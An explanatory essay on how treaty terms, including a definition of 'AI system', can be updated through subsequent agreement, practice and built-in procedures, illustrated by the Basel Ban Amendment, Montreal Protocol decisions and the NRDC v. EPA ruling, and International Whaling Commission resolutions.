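# Updating Treaty Definitions of AI Without Renegotiating the Treaty

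## How the meaning of a treaty can change without a new treaty

Many treaties, which bind states under international law, depend on technical terms such as "hazardous waste", "chemical weapon" or "AI system". These terms can go out of date while the rest of the treaty still works well. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy states, adopted a definition of an AI system in 2019 and reworded it in 2023. This was fairly easy because the definition was in a recommendation, which member governments can decide to revise. A treaty that had copied the 2019 wording would still contain it, and its parties would need another way to update it.

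The obvious way to change a treaty's meaning is to amend its text. States usually join a treaty by signing it and then ratifying it. Signature shows that a government means to take part, and ratification, often after a vote in the national parliament, binds the state. Article 39 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the rules for other treaties, lets the parties amend a treaty by agreement. But a formal amendment normally binds only the states that ratify it. The others stay under the old text, so two versions of the treaty are in force for a while, perhaps permanently.

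The Basel Convention, a 1989 treaty on trade in hazardous waste, shows how long a formal amendment can take. In 1995 its parties adopted the Ban Amendment, which, according to Agence Europe's *Ban on shipment of hazardous waste from rich to poor countries*, forbids the EU's members, the OECD's members and Liechtenstein to export such waste to anyone else. Governments then had to ratify it one by one. The Dutch government's *Amendment to the Basel Convention* lists ratifications by Andorra in 1999, Albania in 2005, Argentina in 2011 and Algeria in 2017, all taking effect on 5 December 2019, so Andorra's had no effect for twenty years. The UK government's *Amendment to the Basel Convention* (2024) gives 22 September 1995 as the date of adoption and 5 December 2019 as the date of entry into force, a little over 24 years later.

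Besides waiting on slow parliaments, the parties disagreed for years about how many ratifications the amendment needed. They settled the dispute in 2011 by agreeing on what one article of the treaty meant, without changing its wording.

### Three routes

Parties have roughly three ways to change what a treaty contains: formal amendment, which is slow, a built-in update procedure, and interpretation. A built-in update procedure lets the parties alter the treaty's lists, annexes or numbers without a new round of ratification. For example, the Basel Convention's *Convention Text* page records that in 1998 the conference of the parties (COP), the regular meeting of all the treaty's members, added two annexes specifying which wastes the treaty covers. That was three years after the vote on the ban and twenty-one years before the ban took effect. Such procedures often work by tacit acceptance,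 under which a change binds every party that does not object in time. They suit lists of substances or species, but they can't change a term in the main text that nobody made adjustable. For such a term, the remaining route is interpretation.

Interpreting a treaty needs no special power, because the Vienna Convention supplies the rules. Under Article 31(1), an interpreter reads the terms in good faith by their ordinary meaning, in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The interpreter is as likely to be a civil servant or a domestic court as an international judge. Together with the context, Article 31(3) requires the interpreter to take into account (a) "any subsequent agreement between the parties" about the treaty's interpretation or application, and (b) "subsequent practice in the application of the treaty" that "establishes the agreement of the parties regarding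 its interpretation". A subsequent agreement takes a common act, such as a joint decision or an exchange of letters. Subsequent practice is conduct (laws, official statements, votes, court rulings, sometimes inaction) from which an interpreter infers that the parties agree. Practice that does not show agreement among all the parties is a supplementary means of interpretation under Article 32. An interpreter may use it to confirm a reading, or to settle the meaning when Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or absurd.

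In 1995, for example, the treaty of the European Union used a generic name, the "ecu", for the future common currency. The fifteen member governments declared that the currency would be called the euro, and that this was the agreed and definitive interpretation of the treaty. Legal writers classify the declaration as a subsequent agreement under Article 31(3)(a).

### What counts as agreement

The International Law Commission's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to interpretation of treaties* (2022) gives the fullest account of how this works. The Commission, the United Nations body of legal experts that drafted the Vienna Convention, adopted thirteen conclusions on the subject in 2018, with long commentaries, and published them in its yearbook four years later. The conclusions are non-binding guidance. In December 2018, the General Assembly took note of them and brought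 them to the attention of everyone who may have to interpret a treaty.

Conclusion 10 requires an agreement under Article 31(3) to be a common understanding of the treaty "which the parties are aware of and accept". Conduct that looks like a position on a treaty's meaning may not be one. Nolte (2014), writing as the Commission's rapporteur in *Second report on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice*, gives the example of people who do not qualify as refugees. Many states give them equivalent protection but do not regard themselves as applying the Refugee Convention, so the practice is no evidence of what that convention means. The Commission also gives the older example of the Russo-Turkish war of 1877–78, when the Ottoman Empire marked its ambulances with a red crescent although the 1864 Geneva Convention prescribed a red cross. The other parties tolerated this for the duration of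 the war, but it did not change the treaty's meaning.

The International Law Commission holds that all parties to a treaty must agree on an interpretation, though not all need to act on it, and that there is no agreement while parties openly hold conflicting positions. Courts have been less strict. In *Loizidou v. Turkey* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights found a "uniform and consistent" practice while conceding that two states might be exceptions.

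The International Court of Justice (2026) was stricter in its May 2026 advisory opinion on whether a 1948 labour convention protects the right to strike. A law firm's summary, Fietta's *ICJ renders its Advisory Opinion on the Right to Strike*, reports that a significant majority of states had accepted that it does, but the Court found no agreement of the parties because a number of states had consistently challenged this or expressed reservations. The majority's practice still counted under Article 32, for which the Court does not require a common understanding of all parties. The American Review of International Arbitration's *International Labor Organization (ILO)* describes the Court as using state practice to support a conclusion it had already drawn from the text. So a few persistent objectors can deny a new reading its strongest legal basis, but other states' practice remains relevant.

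Silence can also amount to acceptance, "when the circumstances call for some reaction". The International Law Commission took that test from the 1962 *Temple of Preah Vihear* judgment, in which the International Court of Justice (ICJ) treated Thailand's failure to protest against clear French assertions of sovereignty as acceptance. The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) thought that silence might count where a party had learned of the others' practice through a notification or by taking part in a forum that discussed it. International courts have been much slower to expect a state to react to another country's parliamentary debates or court judgments, and the Commission adds that a state's silence about an expert committee's pronouncements should not be presumed to be acceptance. A government that hears a new reading of a technical term at a COP and keeps quiet is therefore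 more likely to be treated as having accepted it than one that ignores a foreign judgment on the same term.

### Consensus, and what it leaves out

Under Conclusion 11, a decision of a conference of the parties can embody a subsequent agreement, whatever its form or the procedure used to adopt it, insofar as it expresses "agreement in substance" on what the treaty means. Many decisions are not meant to do this. For example, the parties to the World Health Organization's tobacco convention listed taxes, licensing fees and other ways of paying for product regulation as options that governments could consider. The list implied that these options are compatible with the treaty but did not otherwise commit the parties to a particular reading of it.

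COPs normally adopt such decisions by consensus, meaning without a vote or a formal objection. The International Law Commission stresses that consensus alone does not show that the parties agree on the substance. A delegation can stay silent because it agrees, or because it is outnumbered and wants something else from the meeting. The UN's Legal Counsel advised in 2002 that a party may join a consensus and still dissociate itself from the substance of the text. The advice followed a conference of the biodiversity convention at which Australia formally objected to guiding principles on invasive species, but the president declared them adopted without a vote and the objection went into a footnote. Lawyers can dispute whether that was a valid consensus, but the answer hardly matters for Article 31(3). One party openly rejected the substance, so the decision could be supplementary practice at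 most.

Even if every party does agree, the agreement is not binding as such. Article 31(3) requires an interpreter to take it into account along with the text, the context and the treaty's purpose, in what the Commission calls a "single combined operation" with no ranking among the parts. The Commission describes these agreements as "authentic means of interpretation" because they are objective evidence of what the parties understand the treaty to mean. It avoided the term "authentic interpretation", which lawyers often take to mean a conclusive one. A tribunal could in principle consider a unanimous COP decision along with everything else and still adopt a different interpretation. Under conclusion 9, the weight of an agreement depends on how clear and specific it is, and a decision that states then fail to apply may lose weight.

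Parties that want more than a non-binding common reading can make a binding interpretation, and some treaties expressly provide for one. A non-binding reading is still useful, because a party cannot in good faith simply disown the expectations it has created. A clear disavowal reduces the significance of a shared practice, but only from that date on.

### Where interpretation ends

The International Law Commission is much more cautious about modification, which changes what a treaty requires, than about interpretation, which concerns what it means. In Conclusion 7, the Commission accepts that later agreement or practice may narrow, widen or otherwise settle the range of possible readings, but it presumes that parties who act together intend to interpret their treaty, not amend it. An explicit agreement can amend a treaty, and under Article 39 it need not take the same form as the original.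 Whether practice alone can amend a treaty is contested.

Article 38 of the International Law Commission's 1966 draft of the Vienna Convention would have let parties modify a treaty through any practice that established their agreement to do so. States voted 53 to 15, with 26 abstentions, to delete the article at the Vienna conference in 1968. Many scholars hold that the vote only left the matter out of the convention, and that customary law still permits such changes. Courts have mostly declined to adopt this view. The ICJ said in a boundary case that change by conduct "cannot be wholly precluded as a possibility in law", but it has never expressly found that practice had modified a treaty.

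The European Court of Human Rights has gone furthest in accepting informal change. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights allowed the death penalty as an exception to the right to life. By 2010 all but two member states had signed a protocol abolishing the death penalty in all circumstances, all but three of the signatories had ratified it, and states were consistently observing a moratorium. The Court called this strongly indicative that Article 2 "has been amended". The case is a weaker precedent for informal change than it looks, because nearly every state had by then ratified a formal protocol to the same effect. The WTO's Appellate Body, by contrast, refuses any reading that would modify an obligation, and WTO rules forbid rulings that add to or diminish members' rights. The Commission concludes from these two examples that whether a treaty can be changed informally depends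 first on the treaty itself.

The Commission is cautious for practical reasons. Parties should not use informal means to circumvent the amendment procedures in their own treaty. Informal change can also conflict with national constitutions, which often give parliaments a say, and treaty relations become less stable if practice can easily rewrite the text. Yet the Commission concedes that the line between interpreting and amending a treaty is, in the jurist Ian Sinclair's words, "difficult, if not impossible, to fix". It also acknowledges that states and courts give parties rather wide scope in interpretation, which may even extend beyond the ordinary meaning of the words.

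Article 5 of the 1944 Convention on International Civil Aviation, for example, does not appear, on its ordinary meaning, to require charter flights to ask permission to land on the way. States have long demanded permission anyway, and the general view now is that the article requires it. If this counts as interpretation, then interpretation can change a treaty's meaning quite a lot. Somewhat oddly, parties have more room to make such a change when they all agree on a new reading and describe it as a reading than when they announce that they are changing the rule.

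### Words that move and words that stay put

A treaty term's meaning can sometimes change without any later agreement between the parties. Evolutive interpretation means reading a term by its meaning when the treaty is applied rather than when it was signed. The leading case is *Dispute regarding Navigational and Related Rights* (2009), in which Costa Rica and Nicaragua disagreed about an 1858 treaty that let Costa Rica navigate the San Juan River for purposes of "comercio", and whether that word covered carrying tourists. The ICJ held that "comercio" was a generic term, so the parties must have known that its meaning was likely to evolve, and that they had made the treaty to last for a very long time. It therefore presumed that they had intended the meaning to evolve, and held that the term included tourism.

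Judge Skotnikov reached the same result for a different reason. Costa Rican operators had run tourist trips for at least a decade, and Nicaragua had consistently allowed them without protest, which suggested that the two states had come to an agreement through practice. His argument depends on a record of what the parties did, whereas the majority's depends on a judgement about the kind of word the drafters chose and would have worked even if the trips had only just begun.

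The WTO's Appellate Body applied the same reasoning as the ICJ's majority to "natural resources" in a trade agreement, holding that it was a generic term whose content is "by definition, evolutionary". Courts have tended to give more specific terms, such as the "mouth" of a river, a "water-parting" or a place name, the meaning they had when the parties signed. The ICJ did the same with the "main channel" in an 1890 treaty that divided what are now Botswana and Namibia. Most of these cases concern boundaries, which need to stay fixed even when usage changes.

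The International Law Commission declined to turn the contrast into a rule. Its Conclusion 8 provides only that later agreements and practice may help show whether the parties meant a term to evolve. Some cases do not fit the pattern. In the *Iron Rhine* arbitration, a tribunal let even rather technical rules evolve to keep a cross-border railway arrangement viable. The United States Supreme Court looked at how states had applied a 1929 convention on air travel, found that most still understood "bodily injury" to exclude purely mental harm, and kept that meaning.

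On this contrast, "AI system" looks much more like "comercio" than like a river's main channel, but a threshold written as a number of arithmetic operations does not. It is hard to argue that the drafters meant a number to change over time, so updating an outdated one probably requires a procedure built into the treaty, an amendment, or an agreement that goes far enough to raise the question of whether it modifies the treaty.

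### How the Basel parties counted

The dispute over the Ban Amendment involved most of these rules. Under Article 17(5) of the Basel Convention, an amendment enters into force on the ninetieth day after ratification by at least three-fourths of the parties "who accepted" it, but it was disputed which total the three-fourths referred to. *Ban Amendment*, an account by the campaign group Basel Action Network, describes the rival answers. The "fixed time" approach used the number of parties in 1995, which meant 66 ratifications. The "current time" approach used the present number of parties, so the threshold rose as more states joined. The Basel Convention's *Entry into force of amendment to UN treaty boosts efforts to prevent* counts 187 parties, which would have required 141 ratifications under this approach.

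The UN's legal office advised in 2004 that where a treaty is silent or ambiguous about when to count its parties, the Secretary-General, who receives the ratifications, counts them at the time of each deposit. This practice favoured the larger number.

In October 2011, at Cartagena, Colombia, the COP took the other view. Decision BC-10/3, which grew out of an initiative by Indonesia and Switzerland, declared that Article 17(5) "should be interpreted to mean" acceptance by three-fourths of those that were parties when the conference adopted the amendment. It noted that this did not oblige any party to ratify. The delegates had debated whether they needed a formal amendment, but they adopted the decision by consensus, and many stressed that a COP is the ultimate authority on what its convention means. The decision fits the International Law Commission's conclusions well because it is specific,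 presents itself as an interpretation, and chooses between two readings that the text allows.

Japan, however, asked the conference to record that it supported the current-time approach and had accepted the fixed-time one "only in this particular instance". So the parties agreed in substance on how to count for the Ban Amendment. It is much harder to maintain that they agreed on what Article 17(5) means for the next amendment, because Japan had just told the others that it still read the article the other way. The Commission is careful here too. It treats the consensus and the delegates' remarks as suggesting a subsequent agreement, and then notes Japan's statement.

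The narrower agreement was enough to bring the ban into force. Croatia's ratification on 6 September 2019 completed the fixed-time count, and ninety days later the ban took effect among the 97 states that had ratified. The current-time count would have required 44 more ratifications. Agence Europe noted that Japan was not among the 97.

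## The ozone treaty: adjustable limits and a United States court's refusal

The Basel ban took 24 years to enter into force because governments had to ratify it one at a time. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, expected to tighten its limits often, so they wrote a faster method into the text. They have also adopted many ordinary decisions on what the treaty's terms mean and who may have an exemption. In 2006 a United States court considered some of those decisions and ruled that no court could make an American agency obey them.

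### Adjustments, amendments and decisions

The faster method is adjustment. Under Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), the Meeting of the Parties, this treaty's COP, can change the figure for how much damage each chemical already on the treaty's lists does to ozone, and the limits on how much of it countries may produce and consume. The secretariat must circulate a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting. The parties must try for consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, which must include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest.

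According to *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, an entry in a University of Oregon database of environmental treaties, an adjustment is "binding on all Parties" and normally takes effect six months after the UN, which keeps the treaty's records, notifies them. States do not ratify adjustments, so an adjustment binds even a state that voted against it, whereas under tacit acceptance a state can avoid being bound by objecting in time. *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*, from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), which runs the treaty's secretariat, lists rounds of adjustments in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997 and later years.

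The 1997 round required developed countries to stop producing and consuming the pesticide methyl bromide by 2005. At the same meeting, the parties adopted a formal amendment, which each government had to ratify.

Adding a new chemical always takes a formal amendment. The parties had to adopt one to control hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that do little harm to ozone but warm the climate. According to the UK government's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024), they adopted it on 15 October 2016 and it entered into force on 1 January 2019. That is quick compared with Basel, but the amendment still binds only the states that ratify it. The division makes sense because a government that joined the treaty knew that the limits on the listed chemicals might tighten, but had not agreed to control whatever else the other parties might later add.

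### What counts as a controlled substance

The parties have relied on ordinary decisions to interpret the treaty's terms. Article 1(4) defines a "controlled substance" as a listed chemical, alone or in a mixture, unless it is in a manufactured product other than a container for transport or storage. Gas cylinders and aerosol cans are both containers, so it was somewhat unclear which of them the definition covered.

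At their first meeting, in 1989, the parties settled when a container is storage and when it is part of a product. Under UNEP's *Decision I/12A*, if someone must transfer the chemical to another vessel or piece of equipment to use it, the original container is only storage and the chemical is a controlled substance. If releasing the chemical from the container is the use, the container is part of a product and the chemical inside falls outside the definition. So the treaty covers a 0.4-kilogram cylinder of a listed chemical but not an aerosol can or a fire extinguisher. The parties rejected size as a test because containers of all sizes serve both purposes, and they rejected rechargeability for much the same reason. The decision is a clear case of interpretation because every step works from the words "container", "transport" and "storage".

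UNEP's *Decision IV/12*, from 1992, is harder to derive from the treaty's text. The parties agreed that "insignificant quantities" do not count as controlled substances if they come from accidental production, leftover raw material or traces of processing chemicals, or if they escape during manufacture and handling. Article 1(4) contains no minimum quantity, and the parties did not define "insignificant". In the same decision they asked their technical panel to estimate, by March 1994, the total emissions from these sources, so they excluded these quantities from the definition before they knew the total. A practical treaty probably needs some such exception, but this decision is closer to modification than the ruling on aerosol cans, and a dissenting party could attack it more easily.

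The parties can also reverse a clarification. UNEP's list of these decisions includes one from 1989, on trade in used chemicals, that the parties later annulled.

### Who counts as a non-party

The most contested definition was that of a "State not party to this Protocol". Article 4 bans trade in controlled substances with such states, which gives countries a reason to join. Article 4(9) extends the term to any state that has not accepted "the control measures in effect" for a particular chemical.

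This caused little trouble until the parties regulated hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), milder substitutes for the worst ozone-depleting chemicals, in two stages. The Copenhagen Amendment of 1992 limited their consumption, and the Beijing Amendment of 1999 limited their production. From 1 January 2004, parties to the Beijing Amendment had to stop trading HCFCs with non-parties. Governments disagreed about whether a state that had ratified the Copenhagen Amendment but not the Beijing Amendment counted as a non-party.

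Delegations proposed four readings. UNEP's *Informations communiquées par les Parties sur les incidences de l'entrée en vigueur* (2003) collects the views of nine parties. The EU read the text literally, as requiring a state to ratify both amendments. It argued that under any other reading, a country that had ratified only the Copenhagen Amendment could import HCFCs and pass them on to outsiders. Japan, Brazil and South Korea thought ratifying the Copenhagen Amendment was enough. South Korea argued that the treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a limit on consumption already takes production into account.

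The United States wanted to require both amendments for countries that made HCFCs, but just the first for countries that only used them. Argentina pointed out that developing countries had no HCFC limits in effect until 2016, so it made little sense to penalise them for not accepting any. Sri Lanka's ozone office warned that the EU's reading would do a "great injustice" to countries that produced none of the chemicals.

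The EU doubted that the parties could agree in time and suggested a workaround that left all four readings open. But at Nairobi in November 2003, the parties adopted "a single interpretation" by consensus in UNEP's *Decision XV/3*. It follows the EU's reading for developed countries and exempts developing countries until 2016. Other states got a temporary reprieve if, by 31 March 2004, they declared that they intended to ratify the Beijing Amendment and certified that they were complying with the earlier rules.

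The International Law Commission uses this decision as an example of how a COP decision can embody a subsequent agreement. The decision also had practical effects, as UNEP later named nine states that had missed the deadline and appeared to count as non-parties. They included Belarus, Uzbekistan and four members of the European Community. The Community itself had joined the Beijing Amendment on 25 March 2004, six days before the deadline.

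In 2007 the parties adjusted the HCFC limits and moved the start date for developing countries from 2016 to 2013. The interpretation still gave the old date, so in UNEP's *Decision XX/9* they replaced the relevant paragraph with one that gave the new date. Within about a year, the parties had changed both a binding limit and the definition that depended on it, and no government had to ratify either change.

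### The methyl bromide case

A national court may still refuse to apply such decisions. Farmers injected methyl bromide gas into soil before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes, and few substitutes worked as well. The 1997 adjustment banned it from 2005, except where the parties "decide to permit" the production or consumption necessary for "uses agreed by them to be critical uses" (Article 2H(5)).

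The parties set conditions for this exception at the same 1997 meeting. A country should take every technically and economically feasible step to reduce its use, and should make more methyl bromide only if existing stocks could not meet the need. The United States then asked for about 10,000 tonnes for sixteen uses. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that the parties could not agree on exemptions at their 2003 meeting and held an extraordinary meeting in Montreal in March 2004. There they allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes. It could produce or import up to 7,659 tonnes and had to draw the other 1,283 from stocks. They added that each country "should ensure" that it applied the 1997 conditions and took available stocks into account.

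The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote the totals into a rule in December 2004. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, challenged the rule in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006) lists NRDC's three complaints: that EPA had not reduced new production to account for the national stockpile, which seemed to be at least as large as the 2005 allowance; that it had let users without a critical need draw on that stockpile; and that it had approved the maximum of 8,942 tonnes without checking whether less would do. EPA answered that it had kept to the totals and that the rest of the treaty parties' decisions was only "hortatory", meaning that it urged but did not oblige.

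The court first dismissed the case because the added risk to NRDC's members looked trivial. It reheard the case after EPA's expert explained that the risk was meaningful only when measured over a lifetime. On EPA's figures, each person had about a 1 in 129,000 chance of developing nonfatal skin cancer because of the rule. The court inferred that two to four of NRDC's nearly half a million members would get cancer as a result, which was enough to let the group sue.

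### Why the decisions were not "law"

NRDC argued that the parties' decisions limited what EPA could lawfully do, because the Clean Air Act let EPA exempt methyl bromide only "[t]o the extent consistent with the Montreal Protocol" and the Protocol left the scope of the exemption to the parties.

On 29 August 2006 the court rejected this. Judge Randolph, writing for the court, held that the decisions were "side agreements" that the parties had reached after ratification. He held that they were not "law" within the meaning of the Clean Air Act and that no federal court could enforce them. The court considered Article 2H(5) an "agreement to agree", which courts do not usually enforce even in contracts.

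The judge supported this with a constitutional argument. If the decisions were law, Congress must have either given an international body the lawmaking power that the US constitution assigns to Congress, or authorised changes to a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's consent that the constitution requires. The court did not rule that either would be unlawful. It adopted a reading that avoided the problem, and called the arrangement "an ongoing international political commitment" rather than a delegation of lawmaking power.

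The judge imagined a treaty with France and Germany to conserve fossil fuel. If the three governments later agreed at a meeting to lower their highway speed limits to 45 miles per hour, he wrote, nobody would think they had changed American law.

EPA had described the decisions as subsequent agreements on how to interpret and apply the exemption, which is close to the language of the Vienna Convention. The court accepted that this might be right, but held that such agreements can only clarify ambiguous words, and the details of the exemption were "not ambiguous" but "nonexistent". The parties had filled a gap in the treaty rather than interpreted its text.

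Judge Edwards agreed with the result but wrote separately to keep it narrow. He considered it most important that the decisions did not clarify any ambiguous term. He contrasted the case with *Day v. Trans World Airlines* (1975), in which terrorists had attacked passengers who were past passport control and waiting to board. The court had to decide whether these passengers were already "embarking" under the Warsaw Convention, a treaty on airlines' liability. It relied partly on a later agreement among airlines as evidence of what the treaty's parties had come to expect. Edwards also stressed that the ruling did not settle whether the United States must follow the judgments of an international tribunal whose authority it has accepted.

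The decisions on aerosol cans and non-parties both interpret words in the treaty that readers had disagreed about. An American judge could accept everything in the 2006 ruling and still use the two decisions to work out what the treaty means. The conditions on methyl bromide stocks were more vulnerable because Article 2H(5) does not mention stocks.

### What Congress had and had not accepted

Congress had accepted some treaty updates into American law in advance. The Clean Air Act defines the Montreal Protocol to include adjustments that the parties adopt and amendments that have entered into force. It does not mention decisions, and NRDC and EPA conceded that the methyl bromide decisions were not adjustments. So NRDC could not rely on the statute's definition and had to argue that the wording of Article 2H(5) brought the decisions in. If the stock conditions had been adjustments, NRDC could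 have pointed to a law in which Congress had agreed to follow them, and the court could not have avoided the constitutional question so easily.

Congress was even more careful about the methyl bromide phase-out, telling EPA in 1998 to follow the treaty's schedule "as in effect on October 21, 1998" and to be no stricter. Under that wording, a later adjustment that tightened the schedule would not by itself have required EPA to do more. A legislature can therefore follow a treaty as its parties update it or as it stood on a given day, and Congress did both in the same act.

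### Criticism and defence

Duncan Hollis, who was a lawyer on the US delegation when the parties negotiated the exemptions, criticised the ruling within days. In *NRDC v. EPA*, a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, he wrote that he had never heard anyone suggest that the parties' decisions entirely lacked legal force. He thought the court had considered only two possibilities, that a decision is a political commitment or that it is a rule domestic courts enforce. A decision can also bind a state under international law without being enforceable in its courts.

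The court had pointed out that the other parties never used the treaty's non-compliance procedure against the United States. Hollis replied that they might simply have thought EPA was complying. He also worried that EPA could now ignore even the tonnage limits without legal consequences. John Knox, in a comment on the post, asked what the court would do about adjustments. It could hardly call them political commitments when the treaty makes them binding, but treating them as binding would, by the court's own reasoning, raise the constitutional problem it had avoided.

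Cotter (2008) argued in *Unconstitutionally Limiting Congressional Treaty Power* that "uses agreed by them" plainly prevents one country from deciding alone. He noted that another clause of the Clean Air Act forbids EPA and the courts to read the act in a way that abrogates US obligations under the Protocol. He also answered the speed-limit example well by pointing out that the imaginary treaty did not mention speed limits, whereas the real one banned methyl bromide and expressly left the exceptions to the parties. His argument is weaker where he relies on "shall be binding on all Parties", because those words come from the article on adjustments.

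The case for the ruling is mainly about accountability. *Delegation to International Treaty Organizations*, a post on the American law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, distinguishes giving power to a domestic agency from giving it to an international body that American law does not bind and American voters cannot influence. Julian Ku, one of the scholars the court cited on this debate, welcomed the decision as potentially important in Opinio Juris' *DC Circuit Rejects Delegation to International Environmental Institutions* (2006). Courts in other countries have raised similar objections to informal updating, especially in tax cases.

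A Harvard Law Review note, *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* (2012), takes the other side. Congress routinely delegates broad powers to domestic agencies, and the Supreme Court requires only an "intelligible principle" to guide them. When the note was published, the Court had not struck down a law for excessively vague delegation since 1935. The note finds little reason to be stricter with international bodies, and some reason to avoid it. The parties could not agree in advance on how to phase out methyl bromide, and might have reached no agreement without the power to settle exemptions later.

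The accountability argument is stronger against the conditions than against the totals. When Congress created the exemption in 1998, the treaty's text let the parties decide how much to permit. The parties had adopted the conditions on stocks a year earlier, so Congress could have known about them, but they were in a separate decision that the act's definition of the Protocol does not cover. A case note in the American Journal of International Law, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), points out that the court never decided whether a meeting may attach conditions at all, or may only permit production, as the US government argued. A ruling for the government on that point would have resolved most of NRDC's case without the court having to call the decisions political. The note also treats the constitutional passage as dicta, meaning remarks not necessary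 to the result.

### After 2006

NRDC sued again over EPA's exemption for 2007. This time it argued that EPA had interpreted the Clean Air Act unreasonably and acted arbitrarily in light of the parties' decisions, even if those decisions were not law. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2008), the D.C. Circuit refused to consider these arguments because NRDC could have raised them in the first case. The 2006 ruling therefore stood, but the court did not say whether a decision of the parties can count as evidence against an agency's reading of a statute.

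In 2008 the Supreme Court took up the kind of question that Judge Edwards had set aside. In *Medellín v. Texas* it held that US treaty obligations did not require American courts to give domestic effect to a judgment of the International Court of Justice. The Harvard note takes this as a sign that the Supreme Court is at least sceptical of international delegations. *Medellín* makes the D.C. Circuit's result look less unusual, since US courts are unlikely to give a decision of treaty parties more weight than a judgment of the world's highest court.

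The International Law Commission has rejected the broader idea that a COP's decisions are only political commitments unless the treaty empowers it to make binding ones. The Institute of International Law's *Status and Functions of the Conferences or Meetings of Parties* (2025) holds that the legal effects of such decisions can be identified only case by case. Neither position contradicts the American result, because a decision can have legal effects under international law and still be unenforceable in a domestic court.

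The D.C. Circuit left the executive free to carry out the parties' decisions within the limits of statutes and treaties, and EPA has kept updating its rules as the treaty develops. For example, its 2014 rule *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* revised American restrictions on HCFC trade because the treaty's limits had by then taken effect for developing countries. An American agency can therefore adopt an updated meaning by writing it into its rules. If it does not, other governments can complain, but under the 2006 ruling a group like NRDC cannot get a court to enforce the parties' decision directly.

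## Whaling: resolutions that a dissenting state had not accepted

The parties to the Montreal Protocol decided by consensus who counted as a non-party, but members of the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which runs the 1946 whaling convention, have often voted on such questions. For years a majority of them tried to narrow the convention's exception for scientific research, while Japan was using it to kill hundreds of whales a year. Australia eventually sued Japan, and in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) the International Court of Justice answered fairly directly whether a majority can change what a treaty term means for a state that disagrees.

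### The research exception

The convention leaves its detailed rules to an annex called the Schedule, which the IWC can amend by three-fourths of the votes cast. These amendments work by tacit acceptance. In 1982 the IWC amended the Schedule to set the catch limit for commercial whaling at zero. According to Legal Planet's *Japan Quitting the International Whaling Commission* (2018), Norway entered a formal reservation to this moratorium and kept whaling, while Iceland left the IWC and returned some years later with a reservation. Japan also objected but withdrew its objection in 1986, which Australia attributed to foreign pressure, including the prospect of American trade sanctions.

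Article VIII, in the main text of the convention, lets any government license its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", on whatever conditions it "thinks fit". Such whaling is exempt from the rest of the convention, including the zero catch limit, and the government may let the researchers sell the meat. The convention does not define "scientific research".

Japan began a research programme, JARPA, in the first season after the moratorium took effect for it. Its whalers killed more than 6,700 Antarctic minke whales over eighteen years. Australia saw this as commercial whaling in disguise, and quoted a Japanese official who said in 1983 that the aim was "to ensure that our whaling can continue in some form or another". Japan replied that Australia had taken such remarks out of context, and that it made sense to start collecting data at once because the IWC had justified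 the moratorium by the lack of data on whale stocks. A second phase, JARPA II, began in 2005, with yearly targets of about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks.

### More than thirty resolutions

The International Whaling Commission could not close the exception by lowering catch limits, because research whaling is exempt from them. But it could adopt recommendations, which need only a simple majority and are not binding. By its own count, it had adopted more than thirty resolutions on research permits between the start of the moratorium and 2005. It generally asked governments to stop killing whales for research, to keep research whaling out of whale sanctuaries and to take account of comments from its Scientific Committee, which reviews proposed permits.

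These resolutions differed in strength and support. In 1986 the members agreed by consensus that a government considering a permit should take into account whether its research aims "are not practically and scientifically feasible through non-lethal research techniques". In 1995, without consensus, they recommended that governments permit lethal research only in exceptional circumstances, for critically important questions that existing data and non-lethal methods could not answer. The International Whaling Commission's *Resolution 2000-5* (2000) repeated that test. In 2007 the members asked Japan not to issue permits for JARPA II. The research institute IISD gives the vote as 40 to 2 with one abstention, and 27 countries did not take part.

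A year earlier, according to the Taipei Times (2006), IWC members had voted 33 to 32 for a non-binding statement that the whaling ban was no longer necessary and that whales were depleting fish stocks. If a simple majority could decide the convention's meaning, that meaning might have reversed within a year, depending partly on which governments chose to vote.

### Why the resolutions did not settle the meaning

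Australia sued Japan in 2010, and New Zealand intervened to support a narrow reading of the exception. Australia proposed four tests for scientific research: defined and achievable aims, lethal methods only where no other method would work, peer review, and no harm to whale stocks. It based the second test partly on the IWC's resolutions, which it called subsequent agreement and subsequent practice under the Vienna Convention. Japan replied that Article VIII expressly provides for killing whales, that the IWC had adopted the resolutions under a power to recommend, and that Japan had not supported many of them. Japan accepted only a duty to give the resolutions due consideration.

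The Court accepted that recommendations "may be relevant for the interpretation" of the convention when members adopt them by consensus or by a unanimous vote. But members had adopted many resolutions without the support of all parties, and in particular without Japan's, so these could not count as a subsequent agreement or as practice establishing one. The texts that members did adopt by consensus called on governments to take non-lethal methods into account, but did not forbid lethal methods where others were available.

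So Australia could not find the rule it needed in either kind of resolution. The 1986 resolution had consensus, probably in part because its wording was mild, but it did not contain the rule. The 1995 resolution contained something close to the rule but lacked consensus.

The ruling also fits how the convention works. A member can refuse a Schedule amendment even if three-fourths of the voters support it. It would be odd if a simple majority could use a recommendation to impose a restriction that the member could have refused in a binding amendment.

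### Was the programme reasonable for its own aims?

The Court decided the case without defining "scientific research". It thought Australia's four tests largely reflected one expert's view of good science rather than the meaning of the treaty's words, and it offered no tests of its own. It accepted that JARPA II could broadly count as research. To decide whether the programme was "for purposes of" research, it asked whether the programme's design and implementation, in its use of lethal methods, were reasonable in relation to its stated aims.

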